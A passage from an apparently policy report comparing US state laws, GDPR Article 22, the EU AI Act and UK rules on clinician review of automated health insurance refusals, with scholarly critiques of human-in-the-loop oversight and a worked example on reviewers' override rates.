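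But the bill's history helps the insurer. An earlier version, Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 815* (2025), also forbade using software to "suggest, recommend, generate" or assist in making a refusal, and required a physician of the same or a similar specialty to make it. Legislators removed both provisions, so an insurer could argue that they meant to allow recommendations, and that drafting a letter is "administrative support", which the act permits. The sponsor's statement in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) also describes the bill as banning AI as the "sole basis" for refusal, although the enacted text goes further. It is hard to predict which reading a Texas court would prefer.

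### The clinician must review the case independently

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each refusal based on medical necessity before it goes out. The director must use "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". An earlier draft explicitly banned the use of AI to refuse care. The final wording doesn't mention AI, but it is broader in one useful way, because it also stops a medical director from relying solely on a nurse, an outside contractor or a simple rule-matching program.

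A physician who reads only the drafted letter and signs it breaks this rule, because the draft is a recommendation and she has relied on nothing else. The law is weak because it requires the director to review "the denial" but doesn't say that this includes the medical record. If she also looks at the physiotherapy entry, she can claim to have checked the draft against a second source, but she will still miss the foot.

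California is more specific about what the reviewer must consider. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an AI system, algorithm or other software tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, "by reviewing and considering" the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. California already required a clinician to make such refusals. The bill added the explicit ban on software and the list of what the clinician must review. This may be why, according to the California State Senate, the bill had no opposition when it moved to the Assembly.

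On a natural reading, California law prohibits a physician from signing a refusal after ten seconds, because she can't consider a clinical history without looking at it. But an insurer could give her a one-page machine summary of the history. She could spend five minutes reviewing what looks like a clinical history, though the summary may leave out a symptom such as a weak foot. The law doesn't expressly require her to open the original record. To close this gap, a rule would have to require her to see the source notes and require the insurer to log which pages she opened and for how long.

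The California law's wording is also unclear about approvals. If only a clinician may determine medical necessity, automatic approvals might seem to be illegal too. But the ban on software mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care, so legislators probably meant to allow automatic approvals. The law is also unclear on whether software delays care if it approves most requests instantly but sends the rest to a queue, making some patients wait.

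### Which software and which refusals

A strongly worded law can still fail to cover the system that made the mistake. Suppose an insurer uses a fixed rule that rejects any back scan without six weeks of physiotherapy. California's law would cover this rule because it applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool", and Georgia uses similar language. Iowa's sole-basis clause applies only to an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm or system", which may not include a rule written by a programmer. However, Iowa's separate requirement for a clinician's decision would cover the refusal, because it applies however the insurer reached it.

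Whether a clinician must make the decision also depends on the reason for the refusal. The clinician rules in California, Texas and Arizona cover refusals based on medical necessity (Texas also includes treatments that the insurer considers experimental). They may not apply if software rejects a request because a form is missing, even if the form is in the file. Iowa requires a clinician's decision for any refusal of a prior authorization request, so on the rule's plain wording a specialist would have to sign a refusal over missing paperwork. This protects patients from bad administrative refusals, but it is an expensive use of a specialist's time.

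### Enforcement

The powers in the acts themselves vary a great deal.

| State | Applies from | Enforcement provisions in the act |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Financial penalties for each failure; compliance checks during regular on-site surveys; inspection of the software |
| Texas | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 | The insurance commissioner may audit and inspect the use of automated systems at any time |
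| Arizona | July 2026 | None of its own |
| Iowa | July 2026 for the sole-basis rule; January 2027 for the clinician's decision | Existing insurance-law remedies; suspension of a company's authority to review requests if it repeatedly breaks the rules |
| Georgia | January 2027 | None of its own, but the software must be part of a review plan that meets state standards |

Regulators in Arizona and Georgia may still be able to use general insurance law. In Texas, the power to audit may matter more than the disputed word "partly". The bill's sponsor had complained that the state's insurance department lacked clear authority to monitor insurers' use of AI, and the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025) describes the audit power as new.

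RISE Health's summary lists duties and start dates but reports no penalties under any of these laws. Most of the laws are too recent for that to mean much. California's has been in force since the start of 2025, and evidence is most likely to come from the regulator's on-site surveys, because its reports on them must discuss compliance. Patients can also sue without relying on the new laws, as in a case against UnitedHealthcare that a federal judge allowed to proceed in part on contract claims.

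Regulators will need records that show how reviewers work. A signature proves that a clinician was involved, but not that she read anything. Timing data, which at least one insurer can already collect, would show which reviewers sign in ten seconds. None of the five acts expressly requires insurers to collect it, a serious omission because independent judgment is the hardest of these duties to check from a finished file.

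### Federal efforts to displace the state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but normally only through an act of Congress or a regulation made under one. In 2025 Congress rejected proposals to limit the states' power to regulate AI. Late that year the administration issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to identify and challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. The programme, which campaigns for access to care, argues that an executive order cannot pre-empt these laws by itself, but worries that the threat of litigation will lead states to weaken their protections or stop enforcing them.

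Legislatures have not backed down so far. All seven laws of 2026 came after the order. Iowa's passed unanimously, as did Georgia's in the state senate. In May 2026 the Medicare Rights Center reported that the White House had since published a framework for future legislation, which favours national standards that override state laws. The framework made no detailed recommendations on insurance claims, and Congress had yet to decide how much state protection would survive.

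Arizona's law may be the safest from a federal ban on state AI rules because it doesn't mention AI. Such a ban would be easy to apply to California's restrictions on software, but much harder to apply to Arizona's requirement that a medical director use her own judgment before refusing care, whatever tools the insurer provides.

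## The case for a right to human involvement

American laws require a clinician to be responsible for each refusal mainly to prevent mistakes, so the case for them would weaken if software made fewer mistakes than clinicians. Some lawyers and philosophers think people should have a right to human involvement in serious decisions about them even when the machine is accurate. EU law partly grants this right, but with more exceptions than is commonly believed.

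### Why accuracy may not be enough

Changing one fact in the MRI example shows what this argument adds. The patient has still had only two weeks of physiotherapy, but now he has no sign of nerve damage, so the coverage rule excludes the scan. Within seconds, the software reads every page, applies the rule correctly and refuses the scan, which a careful nurse would also have refused.

One objection to automated decisions is that the insurer has treated the patient as a thing to sort. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, links the EU rule on such decisions to human dignity and to protection from becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue more specifically that people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.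 Unlike software, a medical director can fall ill and need an insurer's approval, which may make her more careful about what she demands of others.

This argument is stronger for prison sentences than for insurance decisions about back scans. An insurer hardly insults anyone by automatically rejecting a duplicate bill, and a medical director who signs refusals without reading them does not put herself in the patient's place.

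Another argument is that people should be heard. In *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron holds that applying a rule to a person means paying attention to that person's point of view. Suppose the patient cares for a disabled wife and cannot leave her for the two hours that each physiotherapy visit takes. This doesn't count under the coverage rule, but a reviewer who heard it could make an exception, or tell her superiors that the rule is too harsh on carers. A generative model could also read his explanation and write a sympathetic reply, but the two sides dispute whether that would count as hearing him.

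In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on the procedures that courts and agencies already owe people. To contest a refusal, a patient needs to know the reasons, have a chance to answer them and reach somebody who can change the outcome. None of this requires a person to make the original decision, so the argument supports human review afterwards more clearly than it supports a human in the loop.

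Aziz Huq, an American law professor, rejects a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he argues that none of several possible grounds, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, justifies such a general right. He would usually prefer an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly one made by a system whose predictions are demonstrably reliable. On this view, a patient who gets a correct answer in seconds, with clear reasons and an easy appeal, is treated with at least as much respect as one who waits a week for a person to sign off.

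Treating claimants consistently is also a form of respect, and human assessors can fail to do it. The Swiss psychiatrists disagreed widely about the same claimants, and a claimant whose benefit depends on which of them gets the file has good reason to feel badly treated. Exceptions also cost the pool money.

Huq's reply is convincing for routine refusals as long as a person decides the appeal. If the same software decides it, nobody can judge that the rule fits this patient badly or consider the carer's explanation. This supports a fairly modest claim, that a person with authority over the decision must be available before the harm becomes hard to undo. That might mean after the refusal of a scan that can wait, but it would have to be before a decision to end a disabled person's home care.

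### Article 22, step by step

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". An insurer still has several lawful ways to automate refusals of claims, although many summaries describe the article as a ban on doing so.

The article applies only to solely automated decisions. An insurer can therefore avoid it by involving a person in each case, although a token signature is not enough. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British guide to human review, requires review to be timely, meaningful and competent.

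The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect him in a similarly significant way. An insurer's refusal to cover an MRI scan almost certainly qualifies, because it settles whether the insurer owes him money and may determine whether he gets the scan. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, but the wording is not limited to refusals. An automatic approval also settles what the insurer owes, so it may need a legal basis too. American legislators have mostly not restricted automatic approvals.

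Article 22 then allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the patient obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

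A stricter rule applies to health data. Even in those three situations, an insurer may base the decision on such data only if it has suitable safeguards in place and either the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A travel insurer could probably rely on the contract to automate a claim for lost luggage, but a health insurer that reads the patient's medical notes cannot rely on the contract alone. Consent is also an uncertain basis, because it must be freely given and a patient who needs his claim paid cannot easily refuse.

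Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers use health data to decide claims automatically if they grant the request in full or apply binding rules on fees for medical treatment. If an insurer applies those rules and pays less than the customer claimed, it must tell the customer about the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The law therefore permits some automated refusals. It also expressly authorises automated approvals, which suggests that legislators thought approvals needed permission.

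### A score that the claims handler nearly always follows

Many insurers would say that software only advises their staff. The EU's highest court considered a similar defence in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the weights given to each factor secret and said that its business customers made the decisions.

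In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, would not have to explain the logic behind it, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

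Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, had asked whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. The CJEU settled the question in the same judgment by calling the article "a prohibition in principle", so an insurer must comply whether or not a patient complains.

Suppose an outside company sells a health insurer a score that estimates whether a hospital stay is necessary. In a year, a claims handler at the insurer receives 1,000 low scores and refuses 980 of the claims. The company's role is much like SCHUFA's, and the insurer's is much like the bank's. Even though the handler signs each refusal, the scoring would probably be an automated decision, which the company could not lawfully make from health data without explicit consent or a suitable law. The patient could also ask the company for meaningful information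 about how the score works.

The answer is less certain if the insurer built the score itself. The gap that worried the judges would be smaller, because the insurer could explain its own model. But if Article 22 did not cover such scores, an insurer could escape it by paying somebody to confirm the output. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering decisions in which people take part but nearly always follow the score. That is a reasonable extension, though the judges did not rule on how much checking a bank employee would have to do.

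The handler's 98% agreement rate is also ambiguous. If 980 of those 1,000 hospital stays did fail the coverage rules, a handler who read every file carefully would refuse 980, only 20 fewer than a handler who read nothing. Taken literally, the "draws strongly" test would cover an accurate score that careful handlers seldom dispute, but not a poor one that they often reject. A better test would be based on what the handler read and whether she notices when the score is wrong.

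### Attempts to loosen Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Digital rights campaigners at EDRi (2026) objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

EU governments, which negotiate through the Council, appeared to agree. Their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. It removed the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The existing article applies until the two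 agree on a text, and the Commission's idea could return during the talks. That change would matter less for medical claims than for other contracts unless the negotiators also relaxed the rule on health data.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

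Article 14 requires something close to meaningful human oversight, but it does not give patients the right to have a person decide their case. It also does not generally require a person to review every case, so a payer could probably comply with a human on the loop. Another provision lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them if it was based on a high-risk system's output.

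Two entries on the Act's list of high-risk uses matter most for health financing. One covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The other covers systems used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The table applies both laws to some common uses, including several from Mathauer and Oranje's list.

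| Use | Does Article 22 apply if software decides alone? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a scheme's total spending | No, because it decides nothing about a person | No |
| Setting a person's health insurance premium | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing households for subsidised public cover | Yes | Yes |
| Refusing a treatment in a public scheme | Yes | Probably |
| Refusing a private health insurance claim | Usually | Probably not |
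| Choosing which clinics to audit | Usually not, because it protects people and not organisations | Probably not |

Decisions on ordinary private claims probably fall outside both entries, which leaves Article 22 as the patient's main protection. The insurance entry mentions only risk assessment and pricing, and a refusal to pay for a scan is neither. The patient's lawyer could argue that predicting his future costs is a form of risk assessment, even when the insurer uses the prediction on claims. She would have a better argument if the private insurer ran part of a statutory scheme, because it might then be acting on behalf of a public authority.

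This is odd, because the insurer would have to oversee a model used to set premiums more closely than one used to refuse operations. Mathauer and Oranje call regulation particularly important for voluntary commercial insurance, and the pricing entry addresses their fear that insurers will use predictions to charge sick people more. But they also warn that machine learning could reduce human judgment in claims review and lead to discrimination, and the list addresses those risks only for public schemes.

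A system on the Act's high-risk list may avoid high-risk status if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Fixed scoring formulas may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A public body that uses such a formula to set care hours might therefore have no duties under Article 14, however serious the effect.

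None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them so that technical standards could be ready first. The new date for standalone systems, which include nearly all health financing software, is 2 December 2027, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). For AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU completed adoption of the amendments on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

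### The United Kingdom's test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*).

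That description is less accurate for medical claims, because the new law keeps a restriction on health data. Without the patient's explicit consent, an insurer can rely on an automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract or has legal authority, and it also meets a "substantial public interest" condition. One of the 23 such conditions in British law covers insurance, including the handling of claims. ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) advises that a decision is not necessary for a contract if a reasonable, less intrusive method would work, so an insurer that could easily have a nurse decide may struggle to meet this test. Public bodies have more scope to automate, because the guidance accepts a general legal power as authority if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it.

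Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

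The regulator has filled in the detail. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

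The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Designing the software does not count as human involvement, and neither do spot checks, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. An insurer with only a human on the loop is therefore making solely automated decisions.

A physician who signs a drafted refusal after ten seconds would fail this test. A physician who reads only a machine-written summary is a harder case, because the guidance does not explicitly require her to open the original record. The same difficulty arises under California's law.

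The guidance may leave a larger gap for simple rules. The ICO reasons that software which only applies a rule that a person set in advance may not be making a decision of its own, and gives the example of a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. An insurer could make the same argument about its rule requiring six weeks of physiotherapy. This argument looks weak if the software has to interpret medical notes to apply the rule, but it might succeed if the software only reads a number from a form. The patient would then lose these safeguards, although the refusal affects him just as much.

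The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, when Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reported that the regulator must also write a formal code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. Firm rules would help. A draft impact assessment from the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

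A patient can ask for a person to review a solely automated decision afterwards. The draft is stricter here about what the reviewer sees. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) tells organisations to give the reviewer access to all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and to have her consider any new evidence from the patient. In the original MRI example, she would have the scanned notes that record the patient's weak left foot. But the insurer has up to a month to respond, or three months if the request is complex, and a patient with nerve damage may need the scan much sooner.

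## The case that human review gives false assurance

The British guidance describes a reviewer with the training, facts and authority to change a decision. Sceptics of human review reply that describing such a reviewer does not produce one. They think reviewers mostly fail to catch the software's mistakes, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt software nobody should use. Most of them want more control over the organisation that uses the software, and still oppose letting it decide alone.

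### Green's two claims

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American risk scores used in criminal justice and child protection. He sorted the documents by their main principle:

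- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that a person keeps the discretion to depart from the algorithm.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful".

Green searched for documents on tools he already knew to be controversial, so these counts don't show how common each approach is. His criticisms matter more than the counts, and he thinks many of them also apply outside government.

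Green first argues that people cannot do what the policies require. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who confirms every output. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and can use it, and the harm may already have happened. Giving reviewers discretion does not solve the problem either, because the research he reviews suggests that people often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. The policies that require "meaningful" input never define it, though they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But he cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong outputs and training failed to eliminate automation bias.

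Some of this evidence applies less well to insurance. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and more people went to jail as a result. But when an insurer's physician sees only proposed refusals, overriding the software always means approving payment. A mistaken override costs the pool money, but no patient loses treatment. Patients are at risk when she accepts a mistaken refusal. Reviewers do not always fail to catch such mistakes. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

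Green also argues that promising human oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this contradictory because courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change sentences, its quality matters, and a judge's discretion does not improve that quality.

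An insurer could use the same defence. Suppose its software wrongly proposes refusal for 100 patients because it misreads scanned notes. If its physicians catch 20 of the errors, the other 80 patients are wrongly refused. If the insurer repaired the software so that it made half as many errors, 50 would be wrongly refused even with no reviewer. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the risk that a regulator who hears "a physician signs every refusal" will stop asking whether the software reads scanned notes correctly. Under Green's rule, policymakers who would not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should have it improved or stop using it.

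### The nearest person takes the blame

Green also argues that human oversight moves blame from the people who choose a system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems like it.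 They raised the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The pilots made a fatal mistake, but other people had put them in a position where it was likely.

An insurer's reviewing doctor could end up in a similar position. Suppose the software misses the MRI patient's weak foot and drafts a refusal. The doctor has 49 other refusals waiting, and her screen shows only a one-page summary. She signs, and the patient's nerve damage becomes permanent. Because her name is on the letter, the insurer can truthfully say that a licensed physician made the decision. But other people bought the software, set her workload and left the scanned notes off her screen. Some of the state laws require a signature and a named reviewer, which makes sense if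 the reviewer has the means to decide properly but otherwise mainly identifies whom to blame.

This comparison has limits. Elish studied public blame rather than legal liability, and she thinks crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts them with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Those accidents came to light slowly, and investigators had already blamed the manufacturer by the time the press reported them. Wrongful refusals usually come to light slowly too. The insurer also owes the patient the money under the policy, whoever signed the letter, and patients have sued UnitedHealthcare itself over its refusals. The insurer's doctor is therefore probably less exposed than a pilot. The greater risk may be that her signature helps the insurer defend a bad system.

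Doctors who treat patients have more to fear from disagreeing with a machine than from agreeing with it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she overrides the tool, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool was right. Agreeing is safer for her, even if it means a needless biopsy for the patient. The law article *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

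### Nine jobs for the human in the loop

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, think lawmakers go wrong earlier, when they add a person without saying what the person is for. The three law professors disagree about whether people or machines decide better, and they take no side. They identify nine jobs the person might do, and one person may do several. The table applies their list to an insurer's physician.

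| Job | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| Correction | Finds errors and bias, and adjusts the result for unusual patients |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it breaks down |
| Justification | Gives the patient reasons for the refusal |
| Dignity | Gives the patient's case a human being's attention |
| Accountability | Answers for the refusal, fairly or as a scapegoat |
| Stand-in | Shows that the insurer has done something about the risks of automation |
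| Friction | Slows refusals down |
| Warm body | Keeps a job that software might otherwise take |
| Interface | Passes information between the patient and the software |

The physician needs different powers for each job. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a refusal, she must understand how the software reached it, but she doesn't need the power to reverse it. She can absorb blame just by being present.

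This explains much of the trouble with the American state laws. A physician who signs after ten seconds serves as a stand-in but doesn't correct errors. If a law requires only that a clinician "participates", a regulator has no standard for calling this a failure, whereas if the law said she was there to correct errors, the regulator could ask what share of them she catches. If legislators will not specify the reviewer's job, Crootof and colleagues suggest making the companies that build or use a system declare it, with lighter scrutiny for a well-defended answer and fines for a misleading one.

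Specifying the human reviewer's job would also make trade-offs explicit. Involving a person may give a decision more dignity but make it less accurate, which could be worth it in a prison sentence but not in a dispute over a duplicate bill. Crootof and colleagues add that professions often defend their own jobs by talking about correcting errors, and they find it predictable that the AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence". That suspicion fits the insurance laws less well, because most of the doctors who campaigned for them send requests to insurers and do not review them. These doctors stand to gain more from getting their requests paid than from keeping reviewers employed.

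### Harms that a single file does not show

In June 2026, an opinion article in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued that keeping a human in the loop works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". The article gives three reasons, according to the summary reproduced in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026): AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale; a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who face several disadvantages at once; and clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning the output properly.

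The article is about treating patients, and its summary relies on social and political theory rather than new measurements. But the point about a single reviewer matters for insurance because it would hold even if she were never tired or hurried. Suppose a model proposes refusing 6% of borderline requests from disabled people who speak little English, and 3% of those from everyone else. Each refusal may look defensible to a physician who reads one file at a time, so somebody has to compare thousands of decisions to find the difference.

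Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want community-owned bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and they would make the organisations that design and use AI liable for it. They would also treat AI as one input to a clinical discussion. They warn that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, oversight that needs someone constantly available is unrealistic and may increase risk. A public insurer with few medical reviewers would have the same difficulty.

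### Making the agency justify the algorithm

Green's alternative is institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for important decisions would have to publish a report showing that the use is appropriate. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would assess how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm would have to pass rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness, be open to inspection, and meet a higher standard where errors do more harm.

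| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide; the algorithm helps only if research shows a benefit |

A reliable program that finds duplicate bills would belong in the bottom left box. Software that misreads scanned notes would belong in the top left, because checking six weeks of physiotherapy takes little discretion but the software gets the facts wrong. Deciding a disabled person's care hours probably belongs on the right, however good the algorithm is.

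An agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must also show that the combination works. Green would start with quick, cheap laboratory experiments on ordinary people, then test the professionals who will use the tool. The agency should adopt the tool only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it, and should keep monitoring it afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed required testing people and algorithms together before use. Under the same rule, an insurer would need evidence that its physicians will catch the software's mistakes.

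In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body must approve the report before the agency can start. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public report and an open meeting. This would suit a public insurer or a health ministry. For a private insurer, the nearest equivalent is approval by the insurance regulator.

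Nicholson Price, one of the three law professors, would eventually rely even less on reviewers. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test whether medical AI is safe with minimal supervision by clinicians, and he wants experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Until then, he would give clinicians clear and limited roles. Adding a reviewer may not always help. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can outperform people using the same AI on some complex medical reasoning tasks, although these tasks cover only part of what doctors do.

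### Can weak review be repaired?

Defenders of human review can accept most of this criticism and answer that the failures come from bad working conditions. Reviewers need time and information, and the physician with 49 refusals waiting and no scanned notes lacks enough of both. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* reports a commentary that sets much the same conditions for meaningful human oversight. The organisation has to provide them, from the time it buys the software until it retires it.

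Green agrees that better design could help, for instance by having reviewers form an opinion before they see the algorithm's prediction. But he doubts it can fully solve the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

This objection is convincing for some insurance decisions but not others. If a model predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing facility, a reviewer may have no better way to estimate the number. But she can find the weak foot by reading page four, without predicting anything.

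### Institutional oversight on paper

An organisation can also treat institutional oversight as a formality. Elish writes that before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, workers were told to test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved the managers money. The plant's rules and records didn't prevent the accident. Oversight also depends on honest information. Crootof and colleagues write that Boeing knowingly misled the American aviation regulator about the automated flight-control system on its 737 Max, which left pilots with inadequate training materials.

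An insurer could mislead a regulator without lying if it tested its software on tidy electronic records, reported excellent accuracy and then used the software on faxed notes. A regulator with few technical staff might approve the report with little scrutiny, much as a hurried physician approves a refusal. Price acknowledges that many hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test AI themselves, and a small public insurance fund may be no better equipped. The continued monitoring that Green demands would help if someone were paid to review the results.

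### The last person who can see an odd case

Even honest and thorough testing mostly measures how a system handles common cases. Crootof and colleagues describe software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. This is reasonable for nearly everyone, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. If one patient in 5,000 has a circumstance the designers did not foresee, software that fails all of these patients can still be 99.98% accurate. If no person reads the file before a refusal, the patient has to notice the mistake and appeal.

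Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system, MiDAS, that accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the reviewers helped, but it suggests that removing them would have made the system worse. Even with review, the error rate was so high that the agency still needed to repair the system or abandon it.

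## Do reviewers catch the algorithm's errors?

The audit of Michigan's unemployment system compared accusations that a person had reviewed with accusations that nobody had reviewed, but it could not show how many of the software's mistakes the reviewers caught. Experiments can show this because the researchers know which of the algorithm's answers are wrong. Green concluded from older research that people usually depart from an algorithm's advice at the wrong times, but the results vary more than that conclusion suggests.

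No published experiment seems to have tested insurers' own reviewers on coverage decisions. The closest evidence comes from people who do similar work, including child-welfare screeners, benefits caseworkers, doctors and people who check court filings.

### Why the override rate is not enough

Two reviewers who override the software equally often can differ enormously in how many errors they catch. An insurer can easily count overrides, but a regulator who takes a rate of 6% as a sign that reviewers really check could be mistaken.

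Suppose software proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 800 are wrong. One reviewer reads the files carefully. She reverses half of the wrong refusals (400) and 2% of the 9,200 correct ones (184), which makes 584 overrides. Another reviewer wants to look busy and reverses 584 refusals at random. Since 8% of all the refusals are wrong, about 47 of his overrides correct an error.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
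|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 584 | 584 |
| Override rate | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 400 | 47 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 6% |
| Correct refusals reversed | 184 | 537 |
| Wrongful refusals that stand | 400 | 753 |

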